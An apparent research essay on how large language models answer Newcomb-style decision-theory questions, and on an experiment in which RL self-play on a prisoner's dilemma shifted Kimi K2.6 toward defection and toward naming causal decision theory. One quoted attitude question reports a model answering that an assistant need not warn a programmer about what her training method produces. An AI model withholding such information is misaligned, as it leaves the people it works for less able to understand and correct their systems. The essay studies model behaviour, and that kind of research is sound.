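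In informal tests in 2025 and 2026, models gave their own view on Newcomb's problem. jacktlab's *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* found in June 2025 that every model tested would take one box. All seven models in the 2026 forum post, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, also chose one box. When the prize dropped from $1,000,000 to $1,001, two of the seven, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, switched to taking both boxes.

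The post suggests that the models that switched to two-boxing were less principled, but this seems wrong if the principle is EDT. With a prize of $1,001 and a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxing has an evidential value of about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010. EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy is above 99.95 percent. DeepSeek and Grok 4 both did roughly this calculation, and Grok still chose one box. A model that assumed a perfect predictor could consistently keep to one-boxing, since it would then get $1 more than by two-boxing.

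The models that answered the smoking lesion problem all chose to smoke, though Kimi had little confidence in its answer. Smoking and one-boxing together fit FDT, but they also fit EDT if the tickle defence works. Most questions were asked only once or a few times, sometimes from a personal account, and the models' confidence changed with the wording.

### From stated answers to acts

A model's stated answer is stronger evidence of what it will recommend when asked a similar question in similar words than of why it recommends it. A commenter on *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega", a name common on the forum LessWrong but not among philosophers. This suggests that they were partly repeating an opinion from their training text. The correlation between capability and one-boxing could have the same explanation, since a more capable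 model may also be better at reproducing what such texts recommend.

Some answers are also hard to attribute to a single theory. One attitude question, quoted in a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes an assistant who notices that a programmer's training method will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT, and asks whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" four times out of four, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone could answer "no" without accepting CDT. Of the questions on which the model departed from the EDT answer, Cooper counts 16 as confounded in this way. On 13 of the other 17, EDT and FDT give the same answer, so those questions can't separate the two theories.

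A model that agrees with a decision theory on one problem may not agree with it on another with the same structure. In jacktlab's pilot tests, models were less willing to cooperate with a copy of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma than to take one box in Newcomb's problem. A model that followed EDT or FDT consistently would cooperate and take one box. A model that recommends one-boxing when it recognises Newcomb's problem might also fail to notice a predictor during a negotiation.

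A better test of behaviour is to let models play for rewards. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of itself. The experiment also measured what the model said before and after training. The payoffs were as follows.

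| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

At each step the model answered every prompt 16 times. The program scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. If the model cooperates with probability p, cooperating scores 2p − 1 on average and defecting scores 2p. The average over all answers is p, which is highest when the model always cooperates, but defecting scores 1 more than cooperating whatever p is. The other answers act as a predictor that samples from the policy, and training pushes the model towards defection for the same reason that the Newcomb learner drifts towards taking two boxes. Bell and colleagues proved their theorem only for value-based learners, and left methods like this one, which adjust the policy directly,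 to future work.

Training converged after 70 steps and also changed Kimi's answers outside the game. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not go through this training, each preferred FDT in all 100 answers.

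Training on acts alone can change a model's stated views, and those views can carry some information about how it was rewarded. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. The environment was designed to produce the effect with few resources. According to the paper, the pressure would probably be weaker and noisier in more general settings with several agents, and developers might easily reverse the change by training for a different attitude.

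Whether Kimi expressed the new view also depended on the question. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, it answered yes in 0 of 20 responses before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. But it never answered yes, before or after training, when asked whether LessWrong, where many users favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma.
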